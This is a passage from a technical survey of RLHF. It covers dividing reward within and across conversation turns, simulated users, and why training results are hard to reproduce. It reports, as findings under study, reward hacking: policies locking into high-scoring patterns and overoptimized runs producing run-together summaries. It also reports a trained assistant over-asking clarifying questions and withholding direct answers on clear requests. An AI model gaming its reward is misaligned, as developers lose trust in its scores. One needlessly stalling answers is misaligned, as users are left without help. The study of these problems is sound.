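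S2T-RLHF divides the reward among sentences first. It deletes single words from a sentence, up to three in turn, and measures how the score changes. From these changes it estimates each sentence's influence, then sets the shares with a formula from bargaining theory that discourages giving any sentence almost nothing. A small network, trained along with the policy, divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The result adjusts the advantage $A$ of the whole response:

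$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-m) + m\,\text{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big]$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, and $m$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The clipping prevents extreme token weights. Since the shares are never negative, a bad sentence in a good response still becomes more likely, as with ABC.

The team trained Gemma-2-9B on Anthropic's dialogues and compared plain PPO with three versions of the method. The sentence-only version splits each sentence's share evenly among its tokens, and the token-only version gives every sentence the same share. The table shows how much PPO's objective changed between consecutive logged steps, and the average divergence from the starting model. The results combine three seeds, and lower numbers mean steadier training.

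| Version | Change in objective, steps 0–1,000 | Change in objective, steps 5,000–6,000 | KL divergence, early | KL divergence, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.0113 ± 0.0337 | 0.0111 ± 0.0256 | 0.0041 | 0.0052 |
| Sentence only | 0.0013 ± 0.0220 | 0.0087 ± 0.0213 | 0.0037 | 0.0062 |
| Token only | 0.0062 ± 0.0234 | 0.0095 ± 0.0170 | 0.0046 | 0.0090 |
| Sentence, then token | 0.0010 ± 0.0130 | 0.0072 ± 0.0136 | 0.0042 | 0.0084 |

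The spreads after the ± signs are too large to be standard deviations across the three seeds. The paper defines the change as an average of absolute values, which can't be negative, and the standard deviation of three such numbers can't exceed 1.73 times their mean. Every spread in the table exceeds that limit, in one case by almost ten times. The spreads probably describe variation between steps, so the table doesn't show whether the versions differ by more than the seeds do. The full method has the lowest average and the lowest spread in both periods, and plain PPO has the highest. The sentence-only and token-only versions rank differently by average than by spread. On the variance of the reward scores, another of the team's measures of stability, plain PPO did best in both periods.

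These comparisons don't isolate the effect of finer-grained rewards. The token-only version and the full method both give each token its own weight, so they are equally fine-grained, but they set the sentence shares differently. When the team replaced equal shares with shares proportional to sentence length, the early change in the objective fell from 0.0062 to 0.0023, even though the rewards were just as fine-grained as before. The sentence-only version and the full method use the same rule for sentences but differ in how fine-grained their rewards are. The full method, which is finer-grained, had the steadier objective but drifted further from the starting model.

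The comparison with other methods varies even more things at once. In one run at a high learning rate, the rewards under ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while S2T-RLHF's did not. But S2T-RLHF also clips its token weights and blends them with the undivided advantage, and either step could have prevented the collapse. The team found that training the token network in advance didn't improve stability, and credits the fixed limits on the weights more than what the network learns. A fairer test would put the same limits on ABC and SCAR.

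In ordinary training, an AI judge preferred S2T-RLHF's answers by about 53% to 37% against plain PPO, 52% to 38% against ABC, and 48% to 43% against SCAR. On the same hardware, plain PPO took 11.7 seconds per step, ABC 13.2, S2T-RLHF 21.2 and SCAR 27.0. Most of S2T-RLHF's extra time went into scoring the altered sentences.

Chen and colleagues did not vary the error rate of the labels, so their experiments don't test whether label noise does more harm when rewards are finer. Li and colleagues came closer by adding random noise to RED's token rewards and adjusting the last one to keep the total the same. RED still beat plain PPO when the noise was as large as the normal variation among the token rewards. This is evidence that a policy can tolerate badly divided credit, but wrong labels also make the total wrong, which this experiment did not test.

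Yin and colleagues found that sentence rewards did better than token rewards on Arena-Hard but worse on AlpacaEval 2, and that rewards for segments shorter than a sentence did better than both. These results don't show that the sentence is the best unit. Many of their "sentences" were also clauses, because they split text at commas and colons too.

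## Assigning rewards across a whole conversation

The methods for dividing a reward within one response assume that the model writes everything between the prompt and the score, but in a conversation the user writes part of it. The model can't fully predict the user's replies, so the same message may lead to a good result with one person and a poor result with another. A message may also help only later, as when a question in the first turn prevents a mistake in the fourth.

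Suppose the student's first message doesn't make clear whether the late assignment has already been submitted. The table shows two conversations that could follow, with invented scores for each reply and for each conversation as a whole.

| Turn | Conversation A | Score | Conversation B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether the student has handed in the assignment | 0.3 | Drafts a request for an extension | 0.7 |
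| 2 | Drafts an apology for handing it in late | 0.8 | Starts again, because the student handed it in yesterday | 0.6 |
| 3 | Adds an excuse that the student doesn't want | 0.4 | Shortens the email, as the student asked | 0.7 |
| 4 | Removes the excuse | 0.9 | Adds a greeting but leaves in a line about the extension | 0.5 |
| Whole conversation | | 0.9 | | 0.5 |

Another student might answer the question with "just write it" and end up with an email that scores 0.2. If 30% of students do this, asking first gives an average final score of 0.69, which is still higher than 0.5. But a single conversation that ends at 0.2 would make the question look like a mistake.

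The two conversations also stop being comparable after the first turn. At turn 2, conversation A's model is writing a first draft and conversation B's model is repairing one, so the scores of 0.8 and 0.6 don't show which made the better choice. Developers could sample several replies at every turn and continue the conversation from each, but even four replies at each of four turns would produce 256 conversations.

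### What the next reply and the final score each miss

If training scores only the next reply, the average for the first turn is 0.5. The question has an advantage of −0.2 and the premature draft +0.2, so the model learns not to ask. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) shows the same reversal in a coding conversation. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One response supplied code based on several guesses, and the other asked about the user's needs. A language model judging immediate helpfulness preferred the code, even though the code turned out to be wrong. A reward computed by looking two or three turns ahead was much higher for the questions.

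There is some evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) measured how often models use clarifying questions and similar moves to establish shared understanding. The frequency of these moves fell by an average of 7.0% after PPO. The longer a model trained with DPO, the less its use of them matched people's.

Training on the final score alone reverses the result for the first turn. The two conversations' final scores average 0.7, so every reply in A has an advantage of +0.2 and every reply in B has −0.2. Training now encourages the question, but it also encourages the unwanted excuse in A and discourages the useful shortening in B. These errors tend to average out over many conversations, but this requires more data.

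As with single responses, GRPO's advantages are all zero when every conversation in a group gets the same final score, even if one included a useful question and another had three wasted turns. Dividing the advantage among the turns doesn't help, because each turn still gets zero. Identical scores are common with pass-or-fail rewards. If one conversation in ten succeeds, 53% of groups of six contain no success.

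Zhang's survey proves that a stored transcript can leave it unclear whether a turn helped or hurt. Suppose an assistant asked a question only when private notes, missing from the transcript, told it to, and every conversation went well. The transcripts would fit two explanations: the users who were asked the question needed it, or the question would have spoiled the other conversations. Developers can avoid this problem by generating new conversations in which the model chooses at random between replies to the same history.

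### Preferences between whole conversations

One remedy is to ask raters which of two complete conversations is better. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that a rater needs to see how the user reacts and what the chatbot does next to judge whether the chatbot should answer or ask for details.

Their method, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), generates two conversations from the same opening, and a preference model estimates which one a judge would prefer. A value model with one prediction per turn then spreads the result over the replies. The goal is

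$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a judge prefers a conversation by policy $\pi$ to one by policy $\pi'$. The best policy in this sense wins at least half the time against any other. Such a policy exists even when preferences run in a circle and no set of scores can represent them.

The team tested MTPO on conversations between a teacher and a student, both played by small language models. The student had a preferred way of learning that the teacher didn't know at first. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, provided the preferences and judged the results. RLHF on whole conversations beat RLHF on single turns in 82% of comparisons when the teacher had 3 billion parameters, but in only 55% when it had 770 million. The best version of MTPO beat single-turn RLHF more than 90% of the time with the larger teacher and 72%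 of the time with the smaller one.

In one baseline, Shani and colleagues continued both conversations to the end for each pair of replies before asking for a preference, then used those preferences as labels for the single turn. RLHF on whole conversations still won 59% of comparisons against this baseline, so looking ahead once was not enough. The researchers suggest that the labels go out of date because they depend on how the old policy would have continued the conversation.

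### Estimating a turn's later effect with simulated users

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, generate fresh continuations as the policy changes. Their method, REFUEL, has the current policy talk to a simulated user up to a random turn. The policy then writes two replies to the same history and finishes both conversations. The difference between the two final scores estimates how much better the first reply was, and training fits the policy to that difference:

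$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right] \approx r - r'$$

Here $s$ is the shared history, $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, $r$ and $r'$ are their final scores, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. For the student's email, the final scores for asking and drafting differ by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With $\eta = 1$, an exact fit multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5.

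A single pair is unreliable because users differ. If 30% of students refuse to answer the question, the difference is 0.4 in most pairs and −0.3 in the rest, which averages 0.19. It takes about 11 pairs for that average to be two standard errors above zero.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama to simulate the user and an existing reward model to score the conversations. Unlike ordinary last-turn training, REFUEL trains on any turn according to the final result and uses conversation histories generated by the current policy. The table separates these two changes, using the same form of update throughout. It shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy to the starting model across 500 conversations.

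| Replies trained | Source of the history | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn only | Existing dataset | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Any turn | Existing dataset | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Last turn only | Current policy | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Any turn (REFUEL) | Current policy | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Each single-turn figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the improvement at turn 5 over training on the last turn of existing conversations is clear, but REFUEL's lead over the third row is not. A policy trained only to continue another model's conversations may do badly after its own earlier replies. Training on its own conversations removes most of that problem, a benefit separate from better credit assignment.

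CollabLLM also estimates a reply's value by simulating the conversation that follows, but usually only a few turns ahead. It samples several continuations and averages a score that combines success at the task, a penalty for length, and a language model's rating of how well the assistant engaged the user. In tests with simulated users, the version that kept training on fresh conversations with DPO did better than a model that was only prompted to ask questions. Its math accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model, and 13.0% of its programs passed their tests, compared with 11.0%. The difference in engagement ratings was much larger, with 60 compared with 46 in math and 92 compared with 62 in document editing, but those ratings were part of the training reward.

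Wu and colleagues also found a drawback when they tested the model on a separate set of questions. After training, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it failed to answer directly in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) describes a simple safeguard against needless questions. Several people write down the answer they would expect to an ambiguous question. A simulated user then answers the model's clarifying question on behalf of each person. The label favors asking only if it leads to more of the expected answers than a direct reply does, and ties go to the direct reply.

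### Combining turn rewards with the final result

If a judge can score the user's situation after every turn, the change in that score can serve as a reward. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, do this for emotional support. A language model rates how far the user is from having three kinds of emotional need met, and these ratings give a distance $\phi$ from the goal. The reward for a turn is the reduction in distance, and the return is the sum of rewards from that turn to the end, with later ones possibly discounted:

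$$r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t, \qquad R_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Suppose the distance starts at 5 and is 5.5, 3, 3.5 and 1 after the four replies. The rewards are −0.5, 2.5, −0.5 and 2.5. Without a discount, the returns are 4, 4.5, 2 and 2.5. The first reply upset the user slightly but has a high return because the conversation went well afterward.

MICA combines the return and the immediate reward. It compares each return with the returns at the same turn in other conversations, because returns vary systematically with the turn number. It compares each immediate reward with all the rewards in the group. The advantage is a weighted average of the two standardized results. This avoids branching at every turn, but the comparison is only approximate because conversations at turn 3, for example, may share little besides their opening and length.

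The table gives average scores over three seeds on EMPA, a test of long support conversations. The two middle methods are versions of REINFORCE++, a variant of REINFORCE.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Final score only | Turn rewards | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Turn rewards and MICA's way of combining them each added about 4 to 6 points on EMPA, while scores varied by only about 1 point between seeds. However, Zhang and colleagues had built their training environment from EMPA, so the model had practiced what the test measures. On two other tests of emotional understanding, the 32-billion-parameter MICA model beat GRPO by only about 1 point.

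In other settings the turn and session rewards measure different things. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent by rewarding each reply under rules about repetition, length and style, and giving a reward at the end for making a sale and following regulations. If the session advantages have a standard deviation of 10 and the turn advantages a standard deviation of 1, adding them and then standardizing the sum shrinks the turn advantages to about a tenth of their size. The team therefore standardized the two separately before adding them. They also used $\lambda = 1$ and no discount for the session reward, so that it reached the first reply at full strength.

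With simulated customers, the agent made a sale in 24.44% of conversations, compared with 22.88% for GRPO and 22.23% before reinforcement learning. Without the separate standardization, the rate was 24.13%, so that step accounts for little of the gain in sales. An agent trained on single turns did worse than the starting model, at 21.64%. These differences are small, and reliably detecting even the 1.56-point lead over GRPO takes about 12,000 conversations per method. Repetition between replies fell much more clearly, from 15.3% under GRPO to 2.7%.

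### Rewarding information

A clarifying question is useful when the answer reduces uncertainty. If a doctor is considering four equally likely diagnoses and an answer rules out two, the uncertainty falls by one bit, whatever the doctor does next. Rewarding this reduction can therefore give a good question credit immediately.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) tested the idea with a 4-billion-parameter medical model and simulated patients. The model could request findings before choosing an action, with a small penalty for each question. Because the simulator had fixed rules, they could calculate the best sequence of questions exactly. In one case of dangerous abdominal pain, the best policy collected four findings before emergency treatment. A model trained with GRPO on the final result acted after one finding. A model that also received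 credit for reducing uncertainty made four requests and chose the right treatment.

Across three training seeds, this credit improved average results on new diagnostic cases and avoided a failure on high-risk cases that occurred with at least one seed under final rewards. But the test set had only two high-risk cases. The right amount of credit depended on the task, and too much made the model ask unnecessary questions. When the model had already learned from examples to gather information carefully, reinforcement learning raised its average reward by cutting questions, but its results on high-risk cases got worse.

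For search agents, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure progress by how likely a frozen language model finds the known correct answer, given the text so far. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ searches or other tool calls, plus a small constant. The basic credit for the next call is

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that lowers $d$ from 0.2 to 0.1 earns a credit of 0.69, while one that lowers it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. The sum of these credits depends only on the first and last values of $d$, so the agent can't collect more by repeating useless searches. TRACE averages the credit over the next few calls, because a search may return only links and the useful evidence may appear when the agent opens one. It adds this average to the usual advantage from the final answer. When every attempt in a group fails,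 the final-answer advantage is zero, but the agent can still learn from searches that found evidence.

On a difficult search test, TRACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are measured against the untrained models, so they include whatever training on the final answer alone would have achieved. The method needs a known answer, which the student's email doesn't have.

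### When equal credit works better

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, found that concentrating credit on particular turns can do harm. Their agent handled retail requests, such as exchanging an order, by talking to a simulated customer and using a database. A program graded the final database, either as pass or fail or by how far it had progressed toward the correct result. For each of five seeds, the team generated one batch of conversations and trained every version of the agent on it for a single update. They scored each version by the average share of required database changes it got right.

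| Training reward | Score | Change from untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.522 | |
| Pass or fail | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| Graded, equal credit for every turn | 0.563 | +0.041 |
| Three grades, equal credit for every turn | 0.560 | +0.038 |
| Graded, credit on turns with visible progress | 0.510 | −0.012 |
| Graded, credit on random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 | −0.016 |

The pass-or-fail reward made the model worse in four of the five seeds. The model learned little from it partly because only 65% of groups contained any difference in score, compared with 90% for graded rewards. A reward with three grades worked nearly as well as one on a continuous scale.

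Giving credit only to the turns with visible progress did worse than equal credit in every seed, although it used extra information. In 98% of conversations, all the visible progress fell on one turn, when the agent changed the database. But the agent first had to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product, and those steps received no credit. Crediting random turns did no worse, since any single turn leaves out most of the necessary steps. In the student's email, the same mistake would be to reward only the last reply in conversation A and ignore the question that made it possible.

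The gain of 0.041 over the untrained model is uncertain. Its standard error over the five seeds is about 0.03, and scores for the same trained models changed by up to 0.16 when the team retested them. The comparison between equal and concentrated credit is more reliable because a larger experiment supports it. That experiment used another benchmark, 20 seeds and the same total credit in each version. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 points compared with spreading it over all turns. The deficit was 1.7 points with credit on about three turns, and it disappeared with credit on every tool call.

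This doesn't contradict all the methods that give turns different credit. REFUEL and MICA's returns both give an early turn credit for what happens later. Zhou and colleagues tried a similar method, which credits each turn with all the progress still to come, and it did at least as well as equal credit. Their simulations also suggest that targeted credit works better than equal credit once a checker can judge about four-fifths of the necessary steps. MICA's judge rates every reply, so it may be closer to that condition if its ratings are accurate. The retail experiment covered only one update, and the comparison could come out differently over a full training run.

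### From simulated users to people

Most of these experiments involved no people in training or testing.

| Experiment | Who or what the model interacted with | Source of the training reward | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student | Language model | Language model's preferences | Language model |
| REFUEL | Language model | Reward model | Language model |
| CollabLLM | Language model | Task results and a language model | Task results, language model and 201 people |
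| MICA | Language model | Language model | Language model |
| Sales agent | Language model trained on sales conversations | Rules and sales results | Language model |
| Clinical questions | Rule-based simulator | Rules | Rules |
| TRACE | Search tools | Known answers | Known answers |
| Retail agent | Language model and database | Database check | Database check |

In CollabLLM's study, people wrote a document with an assistant over at least eight turns. Their satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and they spent 10.4% less time. Some complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

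A larger test suggests that such gains depend on how realistic the simulated user is. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users. The simplest was a language model instructed to act as a user, and another was the same model trained on messages from real users. In writing tasks, 283 people compared the resulting assistants side by side.

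People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the original 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%). The first assistant had adapted to its own simulator, where its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the realistic simulator, it scored 72.9 and the original scored 60.9. Giving the role-playing model different personalities helped somewhat on an automated test, but making it larger did not.

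CollabLLM also used a role-playing model, and people did prefer its assistant, so this kind of simulator doesn't always fail. The projects differed in their assistants and rewards, and CollabLLM explicitly rewarded engagement. Suh and colleagues' assistants received a sparse reward, one graded score at the end of each conversation with no separate credit for turns, and the better simulator still produced a clear improvement. For conversations of up to five turns, a realistic simulated user may matter more than dividing the reward precisely among turns.

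Some findings should carry over to human feedback because they follow from the arithmetic. GRPO gets no training signal when every conversation in a group has the same final score, whether a person or a program assigns it. Scoring only the next reply also penalizes a question whose value appears later. The sizes of the gains are much less likely to carry over, because developers can return a simulated student to the second turn and try another reply, while a real student would remember the first one.

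Having people judge whole conversations would also be expensive. In Anthropic's project, a typical conversation produced about four comparisons between single replies, whereas comparing whole conversations yields one label for every two conversations. None of these projects trained on human comparisons of whole conversations, so they don't show how consistent the labels would be. If a labeler chose the worse conversation by mistake and every reply received equal credit, training would make all the replies in that conversation more likely and all the replies in the better one less likely.

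## Why the same training recipe gives different results

"Reproducing" a result can mean running the original code again on the same data, rebuilding the method from its published description, or testing the finding with a different model, dataset or group of labelers. A rerun can give different results because of random numbers and rounding. A rebuild can also fail because the paper left out an important detail, and such a failure is weak evidence against the original result. A test in a new setting can fail even if nobody made a mistake, because the finding depended on the original setting.

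The table lists what can change at each stage of training.

| Stage | Same code again | Rebuild from the paper | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Nothing, if the file survives | Filtering, shortening of long prompts | Different people, questions and instructions |
| Reward model | Starting weights of the last layer, order of the data | Where the program reads the score, how it rescales scores | Different base model or size |
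| Sampling | Random draws, rounding | Temperature, handling of the end token | Different prompts, longer responses |
| RL updates | Order of the batches, rounding | Dropout, clipping, averaging of the loss | Old settings that no longer suit the model |
| Evaluation | Random draws by the model and the judge | Judge's prompt, extraction of answers | Different judge or human raters |

### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarization project

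Huang and colleagues were the first to openly reproduce how OpenAI's summarization results improve with model size. They chose the summarization work over InstructGPT because summaries are short, quick to train on and fairly easy to judge. They reused OpenAI's labels, so they tested every step after labeling but not the labeling itself. The accuracy of their reward models varied widely from batch to batch.

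Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds per size. They trained each policy with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO on a million summaries, about 8.6 passes over the 116,722 Reddit posts. They used a single learning rate throughout so that other teams would have less to tune, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate at each stage.

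The win rate against human-written summaries rose with model size, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy won nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released. GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, whereas OpenAI used human labelers, so the rebuild confirms the trend but not OpenAI's exact percentages. PPO's summaries were longer than those of the supervised models, which could have swayed the judge, but PPO still won when the team compared summaries of similar relative length.

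The paper lists more than 20 implementation details. Some look trivial until one follows their effect through the training.

Dropout is one implementation detail that can change the results. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and many developers use it to prevent overfitting. PPO's probability ratio should be exactly 1 at the start of an update, because the current policy is still the one that generated the response. With dropout, a token might get a probability of 0.24 the first time and 0.30 the second, because different parts of the network were off. The ratio is then 1.25. With the usual limit of 1.2, PPO stops raising the probability of a good token before the policy has changed at all. Dropout also distorts the KL penalty, which would include a log-probability difference of 0.22 for this token even between two identical models. Huang and colleagues therefore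 turned dropout off at every stage. They give the reasoning but no comparison run, so the size of the harm is unknown.

Padding causes a different problem. Responses in a batch have different lengths, so the program fills out the short ones with padding tokens and excludes those tokens from the loss. Many developers reuse the end token as padding. This also excludes the real end token of each response, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues report that such models often keep writing summary text without ending. Their own models, trained with a separate padding token, learned to stop.

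Training adjusts the reward model's output only at the end token, so its outputs at other tokens have no clear meaning, and a response that doesn't finish has no defined reward. In one summary by a 1-billion-parameter policy, the outputs shown before the end ranged from −7.04 to 0.24, and the output at the end token was 0.65. This is another reason for caution about methods such as RED that use the outputs at earlier tokens. Judging from OpenAI's code and its released model, Huang and colleagues think that OpenAI generated a fixed number of tokens, cut the text at the first end token, and gave a score of −1 if there was none. They did the same, which also taught the policy to finish within the limit.

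These details interact. A model that never learned to stop would get −1 for almost every response, so PPO would have almost no differences in score to learn from. The −1 also works as a penalty only if finished summaries usually score above −1. Human-written summaries score 0 on average, but individual scores can be far lower. In a published example, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave a finished summary from a supervised model −3.4, so leaving the summary unfinished would have earned a higher score.

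Sometimes the paper and the code seem to disagree. In OpenAI's paper, the starting weights of the reward model's last layer come from a normal distribution with the parameter $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the network's width, but the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. Huang and colleagues call this a typo, though the two agree if the paper gives a variance and the code a standard deviation. Someone who took the paper's number for a standard deviation would start a model of width 2,048 with weights about 45 times too small.

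Dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, an optional step, made summaries shorter and lowered the win rate. Policies trained with and without this step did about equally well when their summaries were similar in length. Two teams could therefore both report using PPO and get different win rates mainly because their summaries differ in length.

### When a higher reward meant worse summaries

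The two overoptimized 1-billion-parameter runs, which won less than 20% of comparisons with human-written summaries, ended with higher rewards than the others even after the KL penalty. Their policies had moved far from their starting models, with KL divergences of around 50 and 85. At the team's KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from their rewards, so their reward-model scores must have risen by more than that. Some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces, beginning with strings like "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme".

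The small reward model was probably part of the cause. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on fewer than 40% of summary pairs, which is worse than chance, while the two larger reward models agreed on 73% and 77%. But it can't be the only cause, because other runs of the same size did not collapse. The risk of collapse also wasn't visible in the reward models' accuracy, which had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points between seeds at this size.

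The published checkpoints use the same four seeds for supervised training, reward modeling and PPO. A new seed probably changed the starting policy and the reward model as well as the reinforcement learning, so the results don't show which stage caused the collapse. A team that ran only one seed could have concluded either that PPO works at this size or that it fails, depending on the seed.

Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same comparisons, in the same order, as the reward models. The scores implied by the DPO models were less accurate on held-out labels than the reward models' scores at all three sizes and with all four seeds. One lucky run is unlikely to explain this difference, but the result doesn't show that DPO models write worse summaries.

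### Errors that do not stop the program

An incorrect implementation can run to the end without an error message. Lambert's *Lecture 4* describes several such mistakes. A program may train on the prompt as well as the response, or put the reward on the last position in a padded row even though the response ended earlier. It may also reuse stored probabilities as if they were current, which keeps the PPO ratio near 1, so clipping never takes effect.

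Two correct programs can also give different results if they average the loss differently. Suppose a batch contains one email of 50 tokens and another of 500. Averaging within each email first gives each token in the short email ten times the weight of a token in the long one, while averaging over all 550 tokens gives every token the same weight. Lambert notes that averaging within each response can bias a model away from long answers, while averaging over all tokens can encourage them. GRPO normally averages within responses, but some of its variants don't, so a reimplementation that averages differently from the original may train a model with a different preference for length.

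### Earlier work on PPO

The problem is as old as RLHF for language models. OpenAI's original 2019 code, which trained a model to continue text in a positive or descriptive style, was public, but four years later the code alone was not enough to repeat the experiment. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues published a rebuild whose learning curves were nearly identical to those of the original program. To run the original for comparison, they had to substitute similar texts for data that had been lost or corrupted. The old software also ran only on a machine with eight GPUs of one particular type, which they could find at only one cloud provider.

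One detail from that project is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. OpenAI's code sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and used the same temperature when it calculated token probabilities for training. In an informal test that left temperature out of this calculation, the KL divergence rose too fast and performance got worse, because the program was training with the wrong probabilities. For example, if a model choosing between two tokens gives one a 73% chance at a temperature of 1, that token has an 81% chance at 0.7.

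Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, studied which parts of PPO keep it stable, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model and a reward model trained on human labels. In ordinary PPO, the loss settled and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses better. The policy had fallen into fixed patterns that scored well. Its responses had become longer and more predictable, and it had diverged further from the starting model. The team recommends monitoring these three changes because the reward and loss did not reveal the problem.

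They then changed one part at a time:

| Change to PPO | Effect |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | Little difference from ordinary PPO |
| Standardizing and clipping rewards | More stable, though the same patterns could return in longer training |
| KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 | Lasting stability |
| Bonus for varied output | Worked only with the right settings |
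| Training the value model before PPO | Steadier early training |
| Starting the value model from the supervised model | Similar final results |
| Skipping supervised fine-tuning of the policy | Severe loss of language ability |

Their final version, PPO-max, combines the most useful changes and stayed stable for 10,000 steps. With an English model, human raters preferred PPO-max to the supervised model it started from by 62% to 5% on harmful prompts and by 44% to 30% on helpfulness. The team ran most comparisons of individual changes on a subset of the Chinese data and stopped once it had seen enough, so these comparisons show which settings become unstable more clearly than which ones produce the best model.

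Zheng and colleagues also found that a reward model trained for 200 steps was about as accurate as one trained for a full pass through the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step version. As in the collapsed summarization runs, reward models with similar accuracy led to different policies.

The KL penalty shows why a finding may not carry over to a new setting. Anthropic's team suspected that its penalty was unnecessary, while Zheng and colleagues found theirs critical. Both can be right, because Anthropic's coefficient was 50 times smaller than Zheng and colleagues' and the projects used different models, data and code.

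### Rounding and batch size

Even identical code, data and seeds may not give identical text. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. The number format bfloat16, common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits. In this format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if the program adds the two ones first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258. Many programs keep intermediate sums in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

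The order in which a GPU adds numbers often depends on how many requests the model is processing. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that software for running language models groups requests that arrive together, and the GPU splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can then produce slightly different probabilities because other users sent more requests. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this from cases in which an identical batch gives different results on each run. Those cases arise when the GPU adds numbers in no fixed order, which is now uncommon when a model generates text.

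Most of these differences have no effect, but a tiny change can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens. The rest of the text can then diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. Longer outputs are more likely to change. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, a 40-token summary would change 4% of the time and a 2,000-token answer 86% of the time. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) cites earlier work in which outputs varied with batch size, GPU type and the number of GPUs sharing the model, even though the program always chose the most probable token. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), such changes also affected the accuracy of reasoning models.

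RLHF normally samples tokens at random. A fixed seed reproduces the random numbers but not the token probabilities, which can differ slightly because of rounding. When a random number falls close to the boundary between two tokens, that difference can change which one is selected. This changes the response and its reward, and the resulting update makes later responses differ too. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites studies from 2020 to 2022 in which such differences in training software caused about as much variation as a new seed. None of this work measured how much of the variation in RLHF comes from rounding.

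Rounding seems to have very little direct effect on reward scores. When Huang and colleagues moved the padding from one side of the text to the other, the average score from their largest reward model changed by 0.0005 points, while scores for different responses had a standard deviation of about 1.9. Rounding probably matters more when it changes a token than when it changes a score.

*DiFR* (2025) explains that a model gives identical results on the same hardware and software if developers use routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Another team with different GPUs may still get different text. Results can also vary in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because the choice of subnetworks can depend on other text in the batch.

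### Different software for sampling and training

Many developers now use one program to generate responses quickly and another to update the model. Both load the same weights but perform the calculations differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports clear differences in the probabilities that two such programs computed for the same tokens. At some positions, the most likely token also differed between the two programs.

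This matters because the training algorithm relies on an accurate record of how likely each token was when the model wrote it. If the sampling program chose a token with a probability of 0.20 and the training program calculates 0.25, the response came from a slightly different policy than the one in training. A standard correction multiplies the token's update by the ratio $k = p/q$, where $p$ is the training program's probability and $q$ is the sampling program's. In this example, $k$ is 1.25.

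Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that this ratio depends on two things:

$$k - 1 = (1-p)\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

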